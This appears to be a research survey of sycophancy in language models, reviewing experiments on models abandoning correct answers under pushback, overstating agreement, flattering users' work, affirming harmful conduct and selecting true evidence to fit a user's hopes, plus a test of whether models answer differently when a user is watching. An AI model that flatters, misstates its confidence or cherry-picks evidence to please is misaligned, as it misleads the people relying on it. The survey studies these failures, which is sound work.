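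"Unsupported" is slightly too strong a word for the pushback in this experiment, because the message included an opinion. It read "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong answer and then "Are you sure?" Some of the highest yielding rates also come from questions on which the models were weak. On a set of claims to fact-check, Gemma-3-4B initially answered only 61.9% correctly, then gave up 96.4% of those correct answers. A well-calibrated model with that accuracy would readily change its answers. Llama-3.2-3B's yielding on 91.4% of arithmetic problems is still hard to defend, since the model could have redone the sum.

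When the same reference note was worded as the user's own view, beginning with "I think", all four models made fewer corrections. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 53.7% to 40.0%. If the corrections came only from a tendency to please the user, this wording would have increased them.

### Changing an estimate and reporting it

The model was justified in lowering its credence from 0.70 to 0.61. But if it now says "you're absolutely right", it misstates that credence, because it still rates the user's year as the less likely one. The table applies the same sentence to the worked examples.

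| Credence in own answer before | User is right | Credence in own answer after | Credence in user's answer | What "you're absolutely right" does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 60% of the time | 0.61 | 0.39 | Endorses the less likely answer |
| 0.70 | 80% of the time | 0.37 | 0.63 | Endorses the likelier answer but hides the doubt |
| 0.99 | 80% of the time | 0.96 | 0.04 | Endorses an answer the model has almost ruled out |

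Under Marsili's condition, agreeing with the user is insincere in the top and bottom rows, because the model thinks the user's answer is more likely false than true. In the middle row, agreeing is only overconfident. An honest model in the top row could say that 1974 is possible but 1962 still seems a little more likely.

A model can weigh the user's objection badly or report the result badly, and the reply may look the same in both cases. Trainers can reduce bad reporting with scoring rules that reward honest confidence, but they can't tell which fault a model has from a test that records only the final answer.

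### Changes for the better and for the worse

SycEval records only the final answer, but it sorts changes by direction. Fanous and colleagues call a change from wrong to right "progressive" sycophancy and a change from right to wrong "regressive". They found sycophancy in 58.19% of all cases (43.52% progressive and 14.66% regressive), so about three quarters of the sycophantic changes left the user with a better answer. Simply contradicting the model produced the most progressive changes, and citing fabricated sources produced the most regressive ones. The models they tested are now several generations old.

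The fabricated citations show why the direction of a change is a poor guide to whether it was reasonable. Shapira and colleagues argue that an update should be judged by the support available when the model made it, since the model can't check its answer against the correct one. A convincing forgery can justify moving to a wrong answer, and a bare "no" may not justify moving to a right one. By this standard, some regressive changes were warranted and some progressive ones were not.

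Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reran SycEval on newer open models and focused on the regressive rate because they considered progressive change "not clearly an error". This gives a cleaner measure, but a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score. Pulipaka and colleagues add that SycEval misses failures that don't change the answer. For example, a model can pass while giving the user unearned praise, as long as it keeps its correct answer.

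A better measure has to reward a model for accepting correct suggestions as well as for resisting incorrect ones. Sinha (2026) calls the ability to do both "correction selectivity" and, in *SycoBench-600*, tested seven assistants for it on 600 multiple-choice items. An assistant's willingness to change its answer did not by itself mean that it was selective.

### Asking the model for its numbers

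Counting changed answers misses shifts in probability that don't change the answer, such as the drop from 0.70 to 0.61. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models for probabilities instead. They used tasks with real uncertainty: forecasting how a conversation will end, and judging whether an action is moral or is acceptable in a given culture.

For each item they asked how likely an outcome X is. They then introduced a piece of evidence E and asked for the probability of X given E, the probability of E if X is true and the probability of E if X is false. Bayes' rule turns these into the estimate that the model's own numbers imply:

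P\*(X|E) = P(E|X) P(X) / [P(E|X) P(X) + P(E|not X) (1 − P(X))].

If a model assigns X a probability of 0.5, and assigns E a probability of 0.8 if X is true and 0.2 if X is false, it should raise its probability for X to 0.8 after seeing E. If it raises it only to 0.6, it has moved less than its own probabilities imply. The method works for moral questions because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

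The researchers asked for the probability of X given E under three conditions: nobody expressed a view, a named third party believed X, or the user did ("I believe"). The difference between the last two results separates the effect of the opinion being the user's from the effect of the opinion itself.

That difference was positive and statistically significant in all six models in the main results, but its size varied widely. In Llama 3.2 1B, switching from the third party to the user shifted the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by 1.163, which raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.76. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the shift was 0.069, which raises 0.50 to 0.52. GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.398 in total, but 0.323 of that appeared even when the opinion was a third party's. An ordinary sycophancy test of GPT-4o-mini would therefore mostly have measured its tendency to move toward a stated opinion regardless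 of who held it.

Atwell and colleagues consider this definitive proof that the user's beliefs have an outsized influence. It is good evidence that these models treat users differently from strangers, but weaker evidence that doing so is irrational, because a user who asks about a negotiation may know more about it than someone identified only by a first name.

The researchers also measured how far each stated probability was from P\*(X|E). Telling a model that the user believed X generally increased its error if it had already moved too far towards X, and usually reduced the error if it had moved too little. Suppose a model gives X a probability of 0.6 when its own numbers imply 0.8. If the user says he believes X and the model goes up to 0.78, its error nearly vanishes, but only because the user happened to believe X. Had he doubted X, the same readiness to give way could have moved the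 model further from 0.8. Atwell and colleagues use the term compensatory distortion for cases where social pressure accidentally moves a model that had updated too little towards the rational answer. In Mistral 7B, the error fell by 0.355 where the model had under-updated and rose by 0.081 where it had over-updated.

This result is partly arithmetic, because raising an estimate that is already too high can only make it worse. The study also treats a user's opinion as evidence, but its standard, P\*(X|E), does not account for that opinion. A model that gave a knowledgeable user's opinion the right weight would therefore be scored as making an error.

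In the same study, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent estimates. The model mostly stopped favouring the user but started following other people too. The extra shift for the user's opinion fell from 1.163 to 0.120, while the shift for a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.657.

Atwell and colleagues use "belief" to mean a probability that a model gives when asked, and they make no claim about what underlies it. Their method can therefore show that a model's answers are incoherent, but not that they are insincere.

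### The Pander Score

Assistants seldom give users a probability. They say that something "might well be true" or that the user "makes a great point". Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, estimate the credence that such language conveys. Two other models act as judges and consider what someone who had written the text would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true. They do this for the user's prompt, which gives a value v, and separately for the model's reply, which gives a value c. For each claim, the researchers then fit the line

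logit(c) = α + β logit(v),

where logit(p) is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and α absorbs how plausible the model finds the claim in general. The slope β shows how closely the reply follows the user. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100. At 0 the reply ignores the user's stance, and at 100 it moves as far as the user does. Suppose a model with a score of 28 conveys a credence of 0.50 when the user sounds neutral. If the user sounds 90% convinced, it will convey about 0.65.

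The study tested 18 models on 349 claims, using 32 prompts per claim. Some prompts discussed the claim, and others assigned a task that took it for granted, such as a doctor's request for a report justifying discharge because the symptoms "clearly indicate no serious risk". The study included only tasks in which it mattered whether the claim was true. The table shows six of the leading models as of August 2026.

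| Model | Developer | Conversation | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models scored higher on tasks than in conversation. A model can comply with a task without scoring higher. For example, when two models were asked for a sign that included an exaggerated health statistic, Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign and corrected the number, while Grok 4.6 repeated it.

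On the Bayesian account, a user's opinion is almost always some evidence, so a target of zero needs justification. Botas and colleagues chose claims on which a user is very unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious, and they removed prompts that introduced new evidence. A model that has learned from the published studies should hardly change its answer because one more person has a view, so zero is about right for these claims, though it would be stubborn for the museum's opening date. The researchers acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could do well on their test.

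The rankings are more trustworthy than the numbers. They hardly changed when the researchers used different judges, but one of the two judges, used alone, gave every model a task score 6 to 34 points higher than the other did. The score also measures only what a reply conveys, so a model that has been persuaded gets the same slope as one that is humouring the user.

### The user as one source among several

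Shapira and colleagues argue that research on sycophancy has focused too much on the user. In their view, a model that adopts a user's false claim is revising its answer as it would for any information in a conversation, and its mistake is giving an unsupported assertion too much weight.

They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on difficult multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. They added a sentence to each question endorsing a wrong option, and varied whether the endorsement came from the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts or a lookup tool. The endorsed option was always the most plausible wrong answer according to another model, Llama-3.3-70B.

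Credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own belief did. The user's belief had slightly more influence than a friend's or stranger's opinion that the user passed on. Models followed a source more often when told it had been right on a higher share of earlier questions (20%, 50% or 90%). When a user and a professor endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer mostly chose the one from the more trustworthy source. A user's report that the lookup tool had returned an answer influenced most models nearly as much as the tool itself did.

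It can be reasonable to accept a credible source's answer even when that answer turns out to be wrong. Questions in this test typically have ten options. If a source is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, then by the formula above, the odds of the answer it names are multiplied by 81. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.90 and the source's answer 0.05. The odds start at 18 to 1 against the source's answer and end at 4.5 to 1 in its favor, so the model should switch. The result about reported tool output is more worrying, because anyone can type that a tool returned a particular answer.

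In another comparison, half the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and on those the added sentence endorsed the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%.

These percentages combine right and wrong suggestions, but we can still work out minimums from them. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 56% of the wrong suggestions from the user and at least 96% of those from the credible source. Opus 5 rejected at least 46% of the source's right suggestions, even if it accepted none of the wrong ones. A test with only the user's false claims would have made Opus 5 look much better than Sonnet 5, although part of its advantage was a reluctance to accept correction from anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and the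 figures may not apply to them.

Comparing two models can't rule out that Opus 5 was simply surer of its answers, so Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with itself. Telling a model not to defer to the user made it defer less to credible sources as well, although the instructions mentioned only the user. Across the four models, the drop in deference to the user and the drop in deference to credible sources had a correlation of 0.87.

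### Removing 1,000 weights

To find out whether the two tendencies share machinery, the researchers looked for individual weights that support sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 replies in which each model had abandoned a correct answer because the user doubted it or suggested another. If ℓ measures how improbable the model finds a reply, setting a weight w to zero changes ℓ by roughly

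−w × ∂ℓ/∂w.

If w has a large positive average over the 512 replies, removing it should make such replies less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero, about one weight in ten million.

On new questions with the same kinds of prompt, Llama gave way to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location made almost no difference. The models kept most of their other abilities, including learning a new labelling scheme from a few examples.

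The removal preserved warranted correction less well. The models responded less to experts, textbooks and tools, even though the researchers had used no examples involving any of these when they chose the weights. The table shows how far a claim shifted the log-odds of the answer it named, before and after the removal.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
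| User names a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source names the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the useful effect shrank by 53% and the harmful one by only 35%, which is a poor tradeoff. In Qwen, the useful effect shrank by 25% and the harmful one by 42%. The two effects are evidently connected, but the ratio between their reductions varies by model.

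When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of the weights they found in Llama and 30% of those in Qwen were the same as before. Repeating the original search with fresh examples gave an overlap of about 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen, while a search based on plain factual recall gave about 1%. So the models handle claims from reliable sources partly with the same weights found in the original search. These shared weights could include those of the attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion.

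Ma and colleagues found a similar overlap in heads and neurons, and the same drawback when they trained models instead of removing weights. Training Llama-3.1-8B to stick to its answers on fact-checking questions reduced how often it gave way without evidence by 32.9 points, but also reduced how often it used a reference note to correct itself by 53.7 points.

Removing the weights had no consistent effect on flattery. Llama's average rate of overly positive feedback on users' work went from 49.4% to 49.9%, and its scores for social sycophancy barely changed. Giving way on facts and praising bad work seem to come from different parts of the model.

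### What a private grader can show

Psychologists since Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard have distinguished informational influence, where people go along with others because the others may be right, from normative influence, where they do so to be accepted. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) notes that normative conformity is more likely when others are watching, so a model that agrees in order to please should agree less in private.

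Shapira and colleagues tested this with the same kind of multiple-choice question. In one condition, they told the models that the user would see the answer and might respond. In the other, they told them that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the models towards the wrong option by a similar amount in both conditions.

The models' answers to questions about who would receive the reply, and their choices in a side bet, showed that they had understood the arrangement. One option in the bet paid out only if the user received the reply, while the other always paid a smaller or larger fixed amount. The experiment included this check because a model that ignored the instructions would also have behaved identically in both conditions.

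If a model gives the same wrong answer to a grader who cares only about correctness, and the user will never see that answer, this is evidence against one way of calling its agreement with the user a lie. The traditional definition of lying and its repaired version both require an intention to deceive the listener, which makes no sense when the user won't see the answer. The model has most likely come to favour the answer, in which case its agreement is a mistake.

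The experiment's design doesn't let us conclude much more than this. In both conditions, the instructions said that only factual correctness affected the score, not the user's approval. A model that believed this had no reason to flatter, even with the user watching. The result therefore measures the deference that remains when approval doesn't count, not how much more an ordinary conversation would add. The models also answered with a single letter, so the experiment couldn't detect phrases like "you're absolutely right". A model could choose the same letter for both audiences and still exaggerate its confidence when it talks to the user.

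The model might also agree out of habit, as a longtime yes-man might keep agreeing in an empty room. He wouldn't be trying to deceive anyone, but he might still disbelieve what he was saying, and that could be enough under definitions of lying that require only an insincere assertion. The private grader helps test whether the model intended to deceive, but we would need to examine its activations to tell whether it disbelieved its answer.

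Some of Shapira and colleagues' figures also fit poorly with the idea that models defer because they treat the user's word as evidence. In the tests on the two small open models, some prompts expressed a wish instead of a belief, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option. A wish is not evidence about a science question, but before any weights were removed, Llama gave way to wishes 57.7% of the time, as often as to stated beliefs, and Qwen did so 73.6% of the time, against 51.3% for beliefs. The models may have read the wish as an instruction about what to write. Whatever the reason, they weren't treating the wish as evidence, and the larger models in the audience experiment may have the same tendency.

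Knowing how unsure a model was before anyone spoke would help show whether it gave way to pressure. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) adapts Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group's obviously wrong judgment about the length of a line. The study has models fill a blank in a sentence many times alone, then again after seeing other participants' answers. If a model sometimes chose the group's word when alone, the group may have resolved real uncertainty. If it never did, the change looks more like social pressure. This sign is useful but not conclusive, since a visitor with a brochure could rightly persuade a model of a year it would never have named. Shapira and colleagues required only that the model's most probable answer be correct, so the model may have been nearly undecided on many of their questions.

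A more precise version of the audience test would drop the notice about correctness, let the model reply in its own words, and ask it for a probability. Suppose its reply to the private grader still favored 1962, with a probability of 0.61, while its reply to the user was "you're absolutely right". The objection would have changed the model's estimate by the proper amount, but its answer to the user would still be insincere.

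## Adapting to what the user prefers

When a museum visitor disputes a date, the model has a reason to change its answer. A founder who wants blunt bullet points and already likes one of two company names has only expressed preferences, and liking a name is not evidence that it is better. Assistants should still adapt to preferences, since much of their usefulness comes from fitting an answer to the person who asked. But the same willingness to adapt can also affect a model's assessment of a manuscript or a quarrel. This happens gradually, as the model goes from adjusting the layout of an answer to adjusting which true facts it includes.

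### Changing only the wish

An experimenter can test how far a model adapts to a user by changing only what the user hopes to hear. The model assesses the same two company names twice, once for a founder who hopes the first is better and once for a founder who hopes the second is. It doesn't matter if the layout changes. But if the model also gives a different answer about which name is easier to spell, its assessment depends on the founder's hopes.

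The test needs care when the question is about what the user wants. A diner who loves chillies and one who can't stand them should get different restaurant recommendations, because each is asking which restaurant would suit them. But the answer shouldn't depend on what the diner hopes to hear, such as that the restaurant they have already booked is a good one.

A model that calls every manuscript brilliant would pass a test that changes only the writer's hopes, since its praise never depends on them. The experimenter therefore also has to keep the hopes the same and make the manuscript worse. The model's assessment should then get worse too.

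Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a different test in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. A reply is sycophantic if the user reveals a belief, preference or self-image, the reply moves towards it, and that move compromises accuracy, independent reasoning or appropriate correction. To check the last condition, they ask whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different. The test counts a model that praises everything as sycophantic, but not politeness and warmth that don't compromise any of these. However, applying it requires knowing what the honest adviser would say, which is hard on contested questions, whereas testing whether the reply changes with the user's wish requires only a second conversation.

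A reply can fail either test and still be sincere. A user's wish could bias what the model retrieves, as a stated opinion can, and the answer would then be wrong but sincere, though the model's deference to the user would still be unwarranted.

### Format and length

A model can change the layout of an answer to suit the user without changing what the answer claims. Changing the length is usually harmless too, but shortening an answer can change the claim. Suppose a user wants a one-word reply to whether a train ticket is refundable, and the railway gives refunds only until the day before travel. "Yes" is too broad, and a model that has information about the deadline but leaves it out misleads the user. "Sometimes" is just as short and gives the user a reason to check.

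### Warmth

"I'm so sorry you're going through this" literally reports a feeling, and a model may have no feelings. Most people probably hear it as a polite phrase. It is more deceptive if a lonely user takes it literally and the model responds as if it were true. Either way, the phrase isn't relevant to the user's question, so it shouldn't affect the answer.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that training for warmth does affect the answers. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, ranging in size from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. The original and warm versions answered the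 same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. When users stated a false belief (such as "I think the answer is London" when asking for the capital of France), the gap was 11 points, or 12.1 when they also expressed an emotion. The increases of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract must describe particular models or conditions, since the averages for the four subjects ranged from 4.9 to 8.6.

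Sycophancy explains only part of the 11-point gap. In the same analysis, the gap was 6.8 points when users expressed neither a belief nor an emotion, so the user's false belief accounts for about four points. The warm models would apparently have made the other mistakes without it.

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with style, so the researchers tested other explanations:

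- The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- Their replies were shorter (734 characters on average, against 877), but adjusting for length still left a gap of 7.0 points on plain questions.
- Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style did about as well as the originals or better. The changes ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer.
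- Instructing three models to be warm, without any training, produced similar losses, but they were smaller and less consistent.

The cold models are the best evidence that the style caused the errors. But the rewriting for warmth aimed for "validating language" as well as a friendly tone, so the examples may also have taught the models to validate users. Developers who train companion apps on similar material face the same problem, but the result doesn't show that a warm model has to be less accurate. Pulipaka and colleagues' more careful prompt made one model firmer on the facts without making it colder.

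The experiment also doesn't show whether the warm models were insincere. In one illustration, a warm model tells a user who feels down, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" Ibrahim and colleagues measured the models' answers, not their activations, so they can't tell whether the model still represented the claim as false or failed to retrieve the right answer.

### Validating the user's feelings

ELEPHANT, the benchmark that put Gemini at the less sycophantic end, tests whether replies go too far in protecting the user's face. In the theory on which Cheng and colleagues based it, face includes both a wish for approval and a wish not to be imposed upon. The benchmark measures four things:

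- Validation is affirming the user's feelings.
- Indirectness is avoiding direct guidance, for example by offering suggestions to consider.
- Framing is accepting the assumptions in the user's account without challenging them.
- Moral sycophancy is taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

When users asked for general advice, models validated them in 72% of cases, compared with 22% for human replies. Models avoided giving direct guidance in 84% of cases, compared with 21% for humans, and did not challenge the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60% for humans.

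These behaviours make different claims. "It makes sense that you're hurt" claims that a feeling is understandable, which can be true even if the user behaved badly. Indirect advice claims very little, though it can hide a firm assessment that the user would have wanted to hear. If a user asks how to get an apology out of his sister, giving him five good tips assumes that she owes him one, which may be false. The moral measure comes closest to changing only what the user wants to hear, because it presents the same conflict with the user on a different side.

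The main objection to counting validation as sycophancy is that a person may reasonably want support. Someone who writes about their father's death last week doesn't need to hear what they could have done better. A reply that comforts them and offers no guidance would count as sycophantic on two of the measures, though it says nothing false. Comparing replies with human ones doesn't settle how much validation is right either, because strangers answering in public may give too little.

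This objection is convincing for validation but much weaker for the other measures. A grieving user can need comfort, but no user benefits when an adviser notices a mistaken assumption and leaves it uncorrected. Accepting a feeling is different from endorsing what the user did or concluded because of it. ELEPHANT's validation score can't capture this difference. Pulipaka and colleagues found that it flagged all of their warm but well-founded replies.

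### Matters of taste

If the founder asks which name sounds better, her preference can be a good enough reason to recommend one, since she will be saying it for years. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) accept that matching what the user already has in mind is often right in creative work.

Suppose a founder is choosing between two names and tells the assistant which she prefers. Replying "I like that one better too" claims more than going along with her choice would, because it describes the assistant's own taste. If the assistant would have said the same about the other name, it isn't reporting a preference. This matters little if she takes the reply only as encouragement, but it matters more if she has asked two friends and the assistant which name they prefer and is counting votes.

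### Opposite opinions for different users

The difference between serving a preference and claiming to share it matters more on political questions. Suppose one user supports rent control, a legal limit on what landlords may charge, and another opposes it. Each asks a model for a speech to give at a council meeting. Writing both speeches isn't dishonest, because the opinions in a speech belong to the person who delivers it, just as they do when a human speechwriter drafts it. Each user also knows that the speech argues their side because they asked for it.

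The model can also advise both of them sincerely. "If you mainly want to keep current tenants in their homes, concentrate on this clause" is a claim about means and ends, and its truth doesn't depend on whether the model shares the goal. But if one speech states as fact that rent control has never discouraged anyone from building, the client's values don't make that true.

Now suppose each user asks what the model itself thinks, and it tells the supporter of rent control "I'm in favour too" and the opponent "I'm against it too". These sentences are about the model's own view, so they can be false even if there is no correct verdict on rent control. If the model has a settled view, it misreported that view to one of the users. If it has no view, both statements are false, and the honest answer was that it had none.

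The case is harder when each user's opinion changes the model's view. The model then favours rent control while it talks to the supporter and opposes it while it talks to the opponent, so each statement is sincere when the model makes it. Someone who thinks that models only play characters could say that it played two, both sincere. On this account nobody has lied, but both users are still misled. "I'm in favour too" suggests that someone else considered the question and reached the same conclusion, so each user may mistake a repetition of their own opinion for independent support.

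An experimenter could test whether a professed view is sincere by checking whether it affects the model's other judgments. After the model says it favours rent control, the experimenter could ask it to grade two equally good anonymous essays, one on each side, and to predict the effects of a proposed law. If its grades and predictions are the same as in a neutral conversation, the professed view was probably insincere. If they have shifted towards the user's side, insincerity is less likely, but the damage extends to the model's other judgments. A probe for factual falsehood might not help, because agreement with opinions appears to have its own direction in the model's internal representations.

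Some questions that sound like matters of opinion have factual answers. Batista and Griffiths observe that a chatbot is likely to agree with someone who asks whether movies are getting longer, "or is it just me?", and also with someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. Running times are on record, so if the chatbot agrees with both, at least one user gets a false answer.

### Praise for the user's work

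Encouragement such as "keep going" is advice, but praise such as "this is ready to send to publishers" is an assessment that can be wrong. Calling a manuscript "strong" or "original" is vaguer but still an assessment, and a writer would feel cheated to learn that the model says this about every manuscript.

Batista and Griffiths quote an exchange in which a user proposes a paper on sycophantic AI and belief formation, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro calls it "a strong, timely, and high-impact research topic". The praise may well be accurate. To find out whether it depended on the topic's merit or on what the user wanted to hear, an experimenter would have to propose a dull topic with the same enthusiasm, then present the original topic as a rival's idea that the user hopes to see dismissed.

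A model can adapt the order and tone of its feedback without changing the assessment. It can start with a nervous writer's best chapter, provided it also mentions that the plot depends on an impossible coincidence. If it leaves this out because the writer seems nervous, the review is misleading even if every sentence in it is true. The praise is insincere if the model says the plot works but internally assesses that it doesn't. Making a model better at resisting false claims may do little to reduce insincere praise, since Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that praise and giving way on facts depend on different parts of the model.

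### Taking the user's side

People also ask models to judge their conduct, and a model's approval doesn't always sound like praise. The models studied in Stanford University (2026) rarely told users outright that they were "right". In one example, a user asked whether they had been wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. This sounds like neutral analysis, but it attributes a motive that the model couldn't check.

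That study was *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by much of the team behind ELEPHANT. They tested 11 models on 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They measured how often a reply affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. The models sided with the writers of the Reddit posts 51% of the time and affirmed the potentially harmful actions 47% of the time.

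Their best-known result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". On general advice, human replies affirmed the user 39% of the time. Raw counts in a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) put individual models between 77% and 94%, with an average of 87%. That average is 48 percentage points above the human rate, so the models were more than twice as likely to affirm the user. A 49% increase over the human rate would have put them at only about 58%. On the Reddit posts the gap was 51 points, but no percentage increase can be calculated because the researchers chose posts on which the human rate was zero.

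The figure of 49, which covers both sets of questions, is therefore a difference in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* understated the result by reporting it as "49 percent more likely". The Decoder correctly read the chart in percentage points.

The 87% figure is also based only on replies that explicitly affirmed or rejected the user's action, which excludes more than half of every model's replies to general questions. Across all the replies in the preprint, the models explicitly affirmed the user in about 25% and humans in about 12%. The models still did so twice as often on average, but the gap shrinks to 13 percentage points, and two of the 11 models did so no more often than the humans.

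Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from Reddit and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of approval, compared with disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

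| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with friendly or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval. Participants also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. Friendly wording made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, so a developer who made the replies less friendly without changing their verdict would probably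 not have helped.

The experiments can't establish how much of the effect comes from flattery. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", regardless of what had happened. There was no neutral group, so approval may have made people surer of themselves, or disapproval may have made them doubt themselves, perhaps unfairly. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. That is a fair reason for leaving them out, but a model that tried to judge each conflict on its merits would have been a better comparison. The outcomes were also intentions that people stated straight after the conversation, so the study doesn't show who later apologised.

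The choice of human comparison caused some debate. Shaoshuai Meng raised methodological questions in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues concede that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They defend comparing models with uninvolved strangers, arguing that users often see AI as neutral and objective. This seems right for someone who asks "Was I wrong?", which is a request for a judgment, but it is less convincing for someone who only wants company after an argument.

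### True evidence that fits the user's hopes

In the last step, the model gives the user accurate evidence but chooses it to fit what she already thinks, without praising her or stating an opinion. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that this can mislead even a perfectly rational person.

Suppose a café owner wants to know whether customers like her new menu. She considers only two possibilities, that 80% of the reviews are good or that only 20% are, and thinks the first is 60% likely. She tells a chatbot that she thinks people like the menu and asks it to show her a review. A chatbot that picked a review at random would give her real evidence. A sycophantic chatbot picks as if her guess were true, so it shows her a good review 80% of the time.

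She doesn't know this and applies Bayes' rule as if the review were a random one. A good review is four times as likely if people like the menu, so it raises her odds from 1.5 to 6 and her credence to 0.86. A bad review lowers her credence to 0.27. On average, one review raises her credence from 0.60 to 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.74, although the chatbot's choice depended only on what she said. If she keeps asking, and the chatbot keeps choosing the same way, she will become almost certain that people like the menu, even if most of them hate it.

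In a group of 100 owners with the same credence, 60 might tell the chatbot that people like the menu and 40 that they don't. After one review, the average credence that people like the menu would be 0.74 among the 60 and 0.39 among the 40. The average across all 100 would still be 0.60, so the group would have learned nothing, but most owners would have become surer of what they told the chatbot.

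Batista and Griffiths prove this for any set of hypotheses. Let d₀ be the evidence the user starts with, h\* the hypothesis she states, and d₁ the example that the chatbot then draws from p(d|h\*). Averaged over the hypotheses she might state and the examples she might see, her new credence in a hypothesis h is

Σ_d₁ [p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀) / Σ_h′ p(d₁|h′) p(h′|d₀)] × [Σ_h\* p(d₁|h\*) p(h\*|d₀)] = Σ_d₁ p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀) = p(h|d₀).

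The first bracketed expression is Bayes' rule. The second is the probability that the chatbot produces d₁, which equals the denominator of the first, so the two cancel. The values of p(d₁|h) add up to 1, which leaves the credence she started with.

The owner's only mistake in the proof is to treat the reviews as a fair sample, so the result doesn't depend on wishful thinking. If she knew how the chatbot chose the reviews, she would realise that she would have seen the same kind whatever customers thought, and she would ignore them.

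Every review in this example is genuine, so the chatbot misleads her without lying, by giving the false impression that the reviews are typical. It would be lying if it added something like "most of your customers agree". The selection is insincere if the model internally represents the bad reviews as more typical and leaves them out to please her, but not if it took her remark as a request for supporting examples. Batista and Griffiths list that misunderstanding among the possible causes, alongside training that rewards agreement.

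To test the theory, 557 people played a version of a game the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 what they thought the rule was, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might next see 8-10-12. This also fits the true rule, but it is more likely under the narrower one, so it makes the wrong guess look better. The sequence 2-8-14 would have ruled that guess out.

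| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

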